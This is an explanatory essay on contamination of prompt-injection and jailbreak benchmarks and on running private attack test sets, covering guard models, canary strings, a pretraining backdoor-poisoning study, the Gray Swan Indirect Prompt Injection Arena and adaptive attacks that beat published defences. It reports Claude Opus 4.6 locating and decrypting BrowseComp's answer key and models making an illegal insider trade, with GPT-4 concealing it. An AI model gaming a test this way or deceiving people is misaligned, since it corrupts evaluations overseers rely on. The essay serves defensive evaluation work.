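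But the two tests also measure different abilities. The harmful half of JBB-Behaviors consists of plain requests, such as one for a program that hijacks a computer. protectai-v2 is designed to detect prompt injections, which plain requests don't contain, so a good injection detector might correctly flag none of them. GuardNet's own score dropped partly because the team chose its alarm threshold using the 50 items, which raised the score on them from 0.77 to 0.92. Its 0.714 on JBB-Behaviors is only slightly better than the 0.667 a guard would score by flagging every request.

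#### Measuring the overlap directly

Oblakov and colleagues could search their own training data for test items, which outsiders usually can't do. At least 27.1 per cent of their Russian prompt injection test overlapped with the training data, and their guard caught all but four of the test's 4,417 attacks. When the team removed overlapping items from its tests and scored the guard again, most scores barely changed. The largest change was on S-Eval, a set of jailbreaks, where the share of attacks caught fell from 80.6 to 78.4 per cent.

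Contamination may still matter. The Russian test had only four misses, so removing items could hardly change the score. Training may also have helped with the remaining items if they closely resemble the removed ones. On S-Eval, the guard caught 99.6 per cent of attacks in the category whose standard wording appeared in the training data, compared with 78.4 per cent of the others. Some of that difference may come from familiarity, and some from that category being easier.

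The team had also set aside 156 Russian attacks before development began. The guard missed 9.0 per cent of them, slightly less than the 11.4 per cent it missed on the main development set. But it wrongly flagged 40 of the 71 safe replies that came with them (56 per cent, compared with 4.3 per cent on the development set), a problem the team would not have found by counting only missed attacks.

### Why new attacks may simply be harder

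Young acknowledges that the gap doesn't prove contamination. The new prompts favoured attack styles that seemed likely to succeed, such as harmful requests presented as business or research tasks. The guards may have missed these prompts because the harm was harder to recognise, whether or not the guards had trained on the public ones.

Some of the new prompts may not be attacks. One example in the paper is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up secrets. A guard is arguably right to allow this question. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely, but they could all have applied too strict a standard. Young withheld the detailed attack templates to prevent misuse, which makes this hard for others to check.

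The public prompts also varied greatly in difficulty. Across all ten guards, the error rate was 9 to 28 per cent on categories of plain harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench, 57 per cent on jailbreaks collected online in 2022 and 2023, and 55 per cent on another public jailbreak collection. Developers could have trained on any of these, but guards that had memorised everything public should have done much better on the old jailbreaks. The type of prompt evidently mattered a great deal.

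A fairer comparison would use new prompts of the same type and difficulty as the public ones. Rewording each public prompt comes close, but it can accidentally weaken an attack.

### Testing whether a model has memorised a benchmark

A researcher can also look for memorisation without access to the training data. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this for *PromptArmor*, a defence that uses an ordinary language model to find and delete injected instructions before an agent reads them. With GPT-4.1 as that model, the attack success rate on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 629 attack scenarios, fell from 54.53 per cent to zero. They checked because GPT-4.1 might have memorised AgentDojo, in which case the result would be little evidence that the defence stops new attacks.

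The team tested for memorisation as follows:

1. Take a data sample from AgentDojo and split it at a random point into a beginning and an ending.
2. Give GPT-4.1 only the beginning and let it continue.
3. Compare its continuation with the real ending, using a variant of edit distance, which counts the small changes needed to turn one text into the other.
4. Convert the result into a similarity score, and count the sample as memorised if the score is above 0.6.
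5. Repeat for every sample in the benchmark.

In the simplest version of such a score, a 100-character ending that needed 30 changes would score 0.70 and count as memorised. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.34, and 3.5 per cent of samples scored above 0.6. Shi and colleagues concluded that the model probably hadn't memorised the benchmark.

The test is good evidence that the model hasn't memorised the samples word for word, but a guard can benefit from remembering much less. AgentDojo's four standard attacks use the same few phrases in many scenarios, and a model could recognise these from training without being able to complete the rest of a sample. The 3.5 per cent is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because some emails and bank records are predictable enough to guess. Running the same test on similar, newly written text would show how often guesses alone score above 0.6.

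The team's other argument is stronger. GPT-3.5 came out before AgentDojo and couldn't explain the term "prompt injection". It missed 60.24 per cent of injected samples at first, but only 15.74 per cent once the researchers added a definition to its instructions. A model with apparently little exposure to the subject could therefore detect most of the attacks. Exposure during training could still have helped newer models, which did much better.

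### The insider-trading prompt

Published text might also teach a model to misbehave. Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* examines a prompt that researchers published in November 2023, in which an AI assistant has a chance to trade illegally on inside information. The prompt is well known and can get a model to do something harmful, though it isn't a prompt injection.

Aithos reworded the prompt 200 ways without changing its meaning. Fifty versions were much shorter than the original, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. Aithos ran each prompt 100 times on each model and counted how often the model made the illegal trade instead of refusing.

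| Model | Much shorter rewordings | Original wording | Similar length | Much longer rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | Near 0% | About 31% | Similar to the original | Very low |
| Llama 3.3 | Near 0% | Over 85% | High but variable | High but variable |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Lower than the original | Near its peak | Near its peak | Lower than the original |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

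Aithos concludes that safety prompts can create blind spots when they enter training data. Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 were both trained on data from after the prompt's publication. With 100 runs per prompt, chance is unlikely to explain such large differences, but the experiment doesn't establish that training caused them.

One difficulty is that Qwen 3 did about as badly on rewordings of similar length that Aithos had only just written. Training on the original might have affected how it responded to similar texts, but the scenario's length or structure might equally have caused the failures. Another difficulty is that Claude Haiku 3 shows a milder version of the same pattern, even though its training data should end before the prompt was published. Aithos suggests that the original wording happens to be especially good at producing misbehaviour.

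That explanation could also apply to the newer models. The original researchers published a prompt that had often made GPT-4 trade illegally and then conceal it. A prompt that has worked against one model will tend to do better against others than untested rewordings. The same problem affects any comparison between a published payload and new variations on it, because finders rarely publish payloads that failed.

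To settle the question, a researcher would have to train two copies of a model on the same data, with the prompt added for only one of them. Aithos tested finished models from several companies, so it had no such pair.

### Deliberate poison and published examples

Researchers have run controlled training experiments on poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in training data to change a model's behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues reported what was then the largest study of poisoning during pretraining. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

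Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in gibberish. The aim was to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger, so that the model would write gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100.

The number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant as models grew. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, so larger models would require more poisoned documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The attack still worked on the largest model, although it was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

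The team found the same pattern when it fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether this worked, and increasing the harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

A popular payload could easily appear on more than 250 pages. In the web scan by Khodayari and colleagues, one nuisance instruction had spread to 1,018 hosts. But poisoning depends on a consistent link between the trigger and the behaviour the attacker wants, which a published payload usually lacks. In the experiment, gibberish followed the trigger in every poisoned document, whereas a payload on the web might be followed by an explanation of the attack, a warning or the rest of an unrelated page. Training on such pages is unlikely to teach a model to obey the payload.

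Some publications more closely resemble the poisoned examples in the fine-tuning experiment. A write-up might print a payload followed by a transcript of the agent carrying it out, and a jailbreak dataset might pair each prompt with the harmful answer it produced. The resemblance would be stronger if many sites copied these pairings. Nobody has shown that ordinary write-ups have the same effect as the poisoned examples, but a finder can easily avoid the risk by describing the agent's response instead of printing it after the payload. For jailbreaks, leaving out the harmful answers also removes the part most likely to cause direct harm.

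Deliberate poisoning also has limits. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the safety training that companies give their products. Producing gibberish is also much simpler than misusing an agent's tools, which might take more examples to teach.

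### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique marker that an author puts in a document so that developers can filter it out of training data. It also lets others test whether a model was trained on the document. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, popularized the practice in 2022. Its string contains 32 random hexadecimal digits, and developers can exclude the tests by dropping every page that contains the string.

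Several models have nevertheless reproduced it. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro can reliably output the string, and users have also obtained it from GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and several Claude models. There are 16³² possible strings, or about 3 × 10³⁸, far too many for a lucky guess. If a model produces the right one without access to a search tool, the string was almost certainly in its training data. One person who asked Llama 3.1 for the string through Meta's chat service had to repeat the test elsewhere after finding that the service had looked it up.

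*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* takes the result as a sign that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. That is possible, but *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* points out that people also include the string in ordinary posts about AI testing. It reports that Google's Dave Orr confirmed the company filters its data by searching for the contents of tests instead of the string. Gemini could therefore have learned the string from blog posts without seeing any test questions.

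A model's ability to produce the BIG-bench string proves that some pages containing it got into the training data, but not that the tests themselves did or that any score rose as a result. It also doesn't show which tests might have leaked, because creators of other benchmarks have copied the string into their own files. Failure to produce the string is even weaker evidence, because a model may have seen it too few times to memorise it.

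A finder who publishes a payload can include two canary strings on the page. The BIG-bench string gives the page the best chance of being excluded from training data, because some developers may already filter for it. A new random string can help detect whether a model trained on the page, because a model that produces the string has almost certainly trained on that page or a copy. Neither string helps with a news article that quotes the payload but omits the strings.

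### Filtering by content

Google's approach can catch copies that have lost their marker, but the developer needs to know which text to look for. A new payload on a personal blog won't be on any developer's list. A finder who reports the flaw could ask the vendor to add the payload to its list, but this protects only that vendor's models.

A filter can miss many prompts even when it has the right list. Oblakov and colleagues tried to exclude four test sets from their guard's training data, but 21.3 per cent of the prompts in one set still overlapped with that data. Their filtering rules varied between stages, and the stage that supplied most of the data removed only exact matches of whole messages and flagged near matches for review.

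Stricter rules remove useful data. An early version compared sequences of four characters and removed 92 to 96 per cent of the candidate examples. Another strict rule removed too many harmless examples that the team had paired with harmful ones on the same topic. The guard needed those pairs to learn to tell dangerous requests from innocent questions.

Word matching misses almost all overlap when attacks have been translated. The Russian injection test that overlapped by at least 27.1 per cent has an English version with the same attacks. The team's scan found only 0.07 per cent overlap for the English version, although the guard had trained on some of the same attacks in Russian. Goehausen and Sousa warn that their method for finding near-duplicates can also miss heavy rewording and encoded text.

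### Encrypted archives and gated downloads

A finder can put payloads in an encrypted file so that a crawler collects only meaningless characters. This works as long as nobody posts a readable copy and the key isn't easy to find.

Such protection can be weak, as it was for BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of how well AI agents find information on the web. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking. It found the encryption method and password in public code, but its web tool couldn't open the encrypted file. It then found another copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

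The password was the benchmark's canary string, which appeared in the same file as the encrypted answers, according to flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock*. This still keeps the plain text away from a simple crawler, which may be all that OpenAI wanted. It doesn't stop an agent that can search the web and write code, and developers could use such agents to collect training data.

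The effect on the published scores was small. Anthropic found three more cases where the single agent had reached an answer by an unintended route, and lowered its score from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent. For a multi-agent version, it flagged 11 such cases, blocked the leaks and reran those problems. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct. Evidently, a model can find a leaked answer to a problem it could have solved anyway, so counting every leak as a wrong answer would overstate the effect on the score.

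A stronger arrangement is to require people to identify themselves and accept terms before downloading the key or the file. This blocks ordinary crawlers, and the terms can forbid training and reposting. There is little direct evidence on how well this works for payloads. As with any release on request, a single leak can defeat it. The extra copy of BrowseComp was still encrypted, but it bypassed the one obstacle that had stopped the model. The strictest option is to let nobody download the text, which is roughly the aim of a testing arrangement that Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August.

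The right choice depends on whether the finder wants models to learn from the payload. The researcher with the newsletter pattern could send guard makers some of his newsletters for training and keep others for testing in an encrypted file, giving the key only to researchers who agree not to train on them. A guard's high score on a newsletter it has trained on is weak evidence of how it would handle a new one.

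## Running a private test set of attacks

A held-out set is a collection of test attacks kept from the public and from the developers of the tested models. For example, a researcher might give guard makers some of his newsletters containing attacks and keep the rest for testing. A held-out set is useful because developers can't train on it, but almost every use exposes some of the text to somebody. The best-documented example is the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026. The security company Gray Swan ran it with the British and American government AI institutes and several model developers.

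### How the Arena built its test set

Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. Each participant chose one of 41 scenarios and one of 13 models, whose names the site hid, then wrote text for a fixed place in something the agent would read, such as a customer review. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model judged the agent's reply against the scenario's other criteria, which usually included hiding the action from the user. Participants made 271,588 distinct attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates for individual models ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent.

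Gray Swan then made a reusable benchmark from the successful attacks. It took up to nine distinct attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and reran them on the 13 models and two others. The results depended heavily on which model an attack had originally succeeded against.

| Attacks that had beaten | Number | Success on Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
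| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on the more vulnerable models |

The 44 attacks in the first row worked at least 44 per cent of the time on every other model in the test, compared with 3.2 per cent for the average attempt in the competition. With so few attacks, the true rate behind a measured 44 per cent could be anywhere from about 30 to 59 per cent, but even 30 per cent would give a thief a large advantage. A leak of these 44 would probably do more harm than a leak of all 276 attacks on Qwen, so they should be stored more securely and shown to fewer people.

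A leak would also affect models that the participants had never attacked. Gemini 3 Pro wasn't in the competition, yet 16 per cent of the 2,679 attacks worked on it. That is much lower than the 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it still means that more than 400 attacks worked on a new model. Zou reported in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15 to 50 per cent of attacks from an earlier Gray Swan contest also worked on different models.

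### Who received the attacks

| Recipient | What it received | Benchmark attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The test environment, and attacks on Qwen that had failed on every closed model | 95 (3.5%) |
| Anthropic | Attacks on its own models and on open-weight models | 1,294 (48%) |
| OpenAI | Attacks on its own models and on open-weight models | 1,229 (46%) |
| UK and US government institutes | Everything | 2,679 (100%) |

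The two companies' counts are based on the assumption that each received every benchmark attack the rule entitled it to. Other participating developers received their shares under the same rule.

Publishing the environment was a good decision. Outsiders can see what counts as a success and test any model with their own attacks, while attackers get little they can paste into an email. But a developer can also train its model in those 41 scenarios using new attacks, which could raise its score without any payload leaking. The improvement might not extend to other tasks.

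The case for publishing the 95 Qwen attacks is weaker. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, considered them safe to release because they don't compromise proprietary systems. But people also run agents on Qwen and other open-weight models, and developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. The evidence that the attacks fail on closed models is also thin, because Gray Swan apparently ran each attack only once per model. An attack that worked 10 per cent of the time on each of the ten closed models would have about a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of failing all ten runs. The release probably did little damage, since attacks that work on weak models are easy to find, but ten runs per model would have been a better check.

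Developers need the attacks on their models to improve those models. Many of the 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5 also worked on OpenAI's models, but under the Arena's rule OpenAI wouldn't receive them unless Gray Swan counted the reruns as attacks on OpenAI too. Dziemian holds some attacks back to keep the benchmark valid for future tests. That is a real benefit, but it leaves Gray Swan and two governments with working attacks that the affected vendors may never have seen. A finder who held back a single payload would be expected to set a deadline. An organiser could also set one, by giving every developer the remaining attacks on its models when the next round replaces them.

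It makes sense to give the government institutes the full set because they can run the whole benchmark and don't sell a competing model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes using the data to advise on future competitions and to improve the American institute's own security tests. The drawback is that there are two more complete copies to protect.

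Gray Swan also has a copy and a commercial interest in it, because it sells attack testing and protection for agents. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, techniques from the Arena help train Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. This probably makes Shade's tests more realistic, but customers whose models are tested with Shade may also see attacks similar to the private ones.

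Organisers can also publish everything. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) presents a dataset from a contest in which people attacked an email assistant. Anyone can study such data or train a guard on it, but it can no longer serve as an unseen test.

### How a private set stops being private

#### Developers train on their share

The Arena's organisers intended developers to train on the attacks they received, but the attacks a developer didn't receive may be nearly the same. One participant's 63 near-identical texts worked on nine models. A company that trained on the copies that worked on its own model would probably do better on the copies that worked on its rivals' models, and its score on these "unseen" attacks would then overstate how well it handles new ones.

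An organiser can prevent much of this by dividing the set into families before anyone receives it:

1. Group attacks that come from the same participant or use nearly the same wording.
2. Assign whole families at random to a shared part, a scoring part and a sealed reserve.
3. Give developers only the shared part.
4. Use the scoring part for routine tests, and open a portion of the reserve only for an important comparison.

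#### Test calls carry the payload to the vendor

Testing a closed model means sending the payload to a server run by its developer or a cloud company. When Gray Swan reran the benchmark, it had to send the attacks that beat Opus to the servers running GPT-5 and Gemini. Whether those attacks stayed private depended on what the vendors logged and whether they trained on it. Gray Swan had also asked some vendors to switch off their default filters for the competition, so those vendors presumably knew which traffic was the test.

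A contract that forbids vendors from keeping test traffic or training on it helps, but the organiser can't easily check that a vendor obeys it. It is more reliable to treat an attack as exposed once it has been sent to a vendor. The organiser should therefore keep the reserve off vendors' servers until it is needed, and move each portion to the scoring part after using it.

Repeated testing increases the exposure. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 78 model reports across 17 benchmarks, and the company keeps the test items private so they stay out of training data. But it runs each new release on those benchmarks, so a large developer could receive the same items many times unless Gray Swan replaces them.

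#### People leak

A private test set can leak through staff, who can copy the file, or through participants, who already have their own attacks. Gray Swan forbids Arena participants from sharing jailbreaks until it has awarded all the prizes in a challenge, unless that challenge has its own rule. After that, a participant could publish an entire family of attacks in a blog post. In the 2026 results, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88 per cent of the activity, so a few of them could expose much of the set.

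For its most sensitive contests, Gray Swan uses vetted participants who sign nondisclosure agreements, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. A public competition can't rely on this without losing many of its participants. Its organiser can at least:

- give access to named people, and put a different marker in each person's copy
- store the strongest attacks separately
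- search the web every month for short, harmless fragments of the texts, because typing a whole payload into a search engine would itself leak it
- move a family to the shared part as soon as any member of it appears in public.

#### Repeated scoring reveals the answers

A developer can tune a model to a test without reading any of the attacks, by submitting many versions and reporting the best result. Suppose the scoring part contains 500 attacks and a developer submits 20 versions of a model, each with a true attack success rate of 5 per cent. Each measured rate has a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 500), or 0.97 percentage points. The lowest of 20 independent results will on average be about 1.87 standard errors below the true rate, so the developer could report roughly 3.2 per cent without having improved the model. The effect would be smaller if the versions tended to fail on the same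 attacks.

Detailed results make tuning to the test even easier, because a developer who learns which scenarios failed can work on those. An organiser should limit the number of versions it scores, return only an overall rate, and test the release version once, on an unused part of the reserve. The developer can still get detailed feedback from the shared part of the test set.

### Replacing the attacks on a schedule

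A private test set goes out of date even if it never leaks. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported that the company's latest models had already saturated commonly used robustness tests, doing so well that the tests could no longer measure progress. Reflection ran one fixed attack from AgentDojo on 11 models, with 949 trials per model, and two models never failed.

Dziemian planned to refresh the Arena every quarter, but rounds have been more frequent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August. On October 20 Gray Swan opened its largest contest so far, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection. The contest added new scenarios every week until November 2, as Kahn reported. The original 41 scenarios are public, so new scenarios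 matter as much as new attacks.

Replacing attacks makes scores harder to compare over time. A model that scores 4 per cent on the spring set and 2 per cent on the autumn set may have improved, or the autumn attacks may be weaker. Running both sets on several unchanged models would show whether the attacks had become weaker. The Arena's conditions may also have changed. Gray Swan tested the first round's models without the vendors' extra filters, but its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn in October that every model on the public Arena is a "guardrailed" version. If he meant that the filters were on, the two rounds' success rates are not directly comparable.

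A steady supply of new attacks also depends on people who can write them. Fredrikson said that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the leading models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. If the same few experts write the attacks for every round, the new attacks may still resemble the old ones.

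### Comparing shared and unshared attacks

An organiser can estimate how much familiarity with the attacks affects a developer's score by comparing its results on shared and unshared attacks. The two sets must be equally hard to begin with. The Arena's division doesn't meet this condition, because each developer received the attacks that had beaten its own models, and those would work better on its models than attacks that had beaten another developer's. Splitting the attacks at random avoids this problem.

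In an example with invented numbers, an organiser has 800 attacks on one company's model and gives the company a randomly chosen half.

| Model | Shared attacks that worked | Unshared attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, from before the sharing | 82 of 400 (20.5%) | 78 of 400 (19.5%) |
| New model | 12 of 400 (3.0%) | 36 of 400 (9.0%) |

The old model's results confirm that the halves were about equally hard. For the new model, the gap is 6.0 percentage points. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of attacks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap is

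(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

With these counts, the interval is 6.0 ± 3.3, or 2.7 to 9.3 points. The company's training evidently worked better on the shared attacks, but it also helped against the unshared ones, where the rate fell from 19.5 to 9.0 per cent. The organiser should publish the 9.0 per cent as the model's score.

That interval assumes the 800 attacks are independent, which is unlikely. If each family contains eight texts and results within a family have a correlation of 0.5, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.5 = 4.5. The margin of error then grows by √4.5, to about 6.9 points, and the interval runs from −0.9 to 12.9, so the gap could be zero. An organiser who wants a clear answer needs more families, because more versions of the same attack help very little.

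This also limits what anyone can learn from the rarest attacks. Splitting the 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5 would leave 22 in each half. At the rates in the example, fewer than one of the shared attacks and about two of the unshared ones would succeed.

The comparison can also miss leaks. If a vendor has trained on logs of both halves, both rates will fall and the gap between them will be small. Only new attacks, or a reserve the vendor has never received, would reveal the leak.

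### Letting outsiders check a secret test

The public has to trust a private benchmark's scores without seeing the evidence. This is a serious objection, particularly when the organiser sells services to the companies it ranks. Judges make mistakes, some attacks may be faulty, and an organiser could choose attacks that happen to favour a client.

The Arena partly addresses the objection, because researchers can look for faulty rules in its public scoring system and the government institutes can rerun the complete benchmark. Neither safeguard helps much if nobody uses it, so an institute that holds the full set should publish its own scores for at least a few models and report any differences from Gray Swan's.

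An organiser can publish a hash of each set, with random characters added, before testing begins. After retiring the set, it can let vetted researchers confirm that the attacks are the ones it used and judge a sample of the results themselves. Full publication may have to wait, because an attack that no longer works on the newest models may still work on older ones that people use.

An outsider can verify in March that an organiser used certain attacks in October, but not that the vendor hadn't seen them before the test. Even so, a secret test with delayed checks is probably better evidence than an open test that every developer could have trained on.

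### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Keeping the test set private doesn't address the other main objection, which is that fixed payloads can't adapt to a defence, whereas a real attacker can see an attempt fail and try something else.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

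Two of the defences rely on prompting. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against these defences, but adaptive automated attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2 per cent with the fixed attacks to 96 per cent with adaptive ones. PIGuard did best of four separate attack detectors, but attackers still got past it 71 per cent of the time.

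Human attackers did even better than the automated ones. The more than 500 participants in an online contest collectively succeeded in every case on a selected group of scenarios and defences. An automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of those cases, and the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

These results show that attackers can break the defences, but not how often they would do so in practice. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed large amounts of computing, and their automated attacker could see how confident the detectors were. Most real attackers would have less computing power and information. The success rates also aren't directly comparable, because a fixed test gives each attack one chance, while an adaptive attacker can keep revising. But real attackers can also revise, so the gap is a good reason not to treat a low success rate on a fixed test as proof of safety.

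Newer work points the same way. *PIArena* (2026) reports that existing defences do well on two older general benchmarks but show their limits against an attack that adapts to feedback. Reflection's results for its Beam model are a good illustration from November. One fixed attack succeeded in 3.1 per cent of trials, and in 0.3 per cent once Reflection added a short policy telling the agent to ignore instructions in tool output. Reflection notes that this doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt. Gray Swan separately ran Shade on 85 recorded agent tasks, with up to 200 attempts at each. Individual attempts rarely worked, but the search could still find a successful attack in most scenarios. (Shade ran in different software and had trained against Claude models, so the two tests differ in more than persistence.)

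The Arena's benchmark has this weakness even though participants revised their attacks by testing them against the models of late 2025. Gray Swan saved the successful attacks as a fixed set. When it reran that set on Opus 4.5, only 2.5 per cent worked, although participants had broken the same model in 13 of 37 scenarios.

The same caution applies to the browser test in which no attack got past Claude Opus 5 and its added checks. The testers wrote those attacks for an older model and might do better after a week with Opus 5 itself.

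Keeping the scenarios private and having people write new attacks for each model would be a better test. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic did roughly this for Opus 4.8, when professional testers attacked it in 129 web environments that the company had held out of its training. Live testing costs far more than rerunning a fixed set of attacks, so an organiser could use the fixed set to compare every new version and save live testing for major releases. The organiser should report both the share of live attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios that attackers broke within a stated number of attempts. The successful attacks can then go into the next held-out set, with a date set for disclosing them to every affected vendor.
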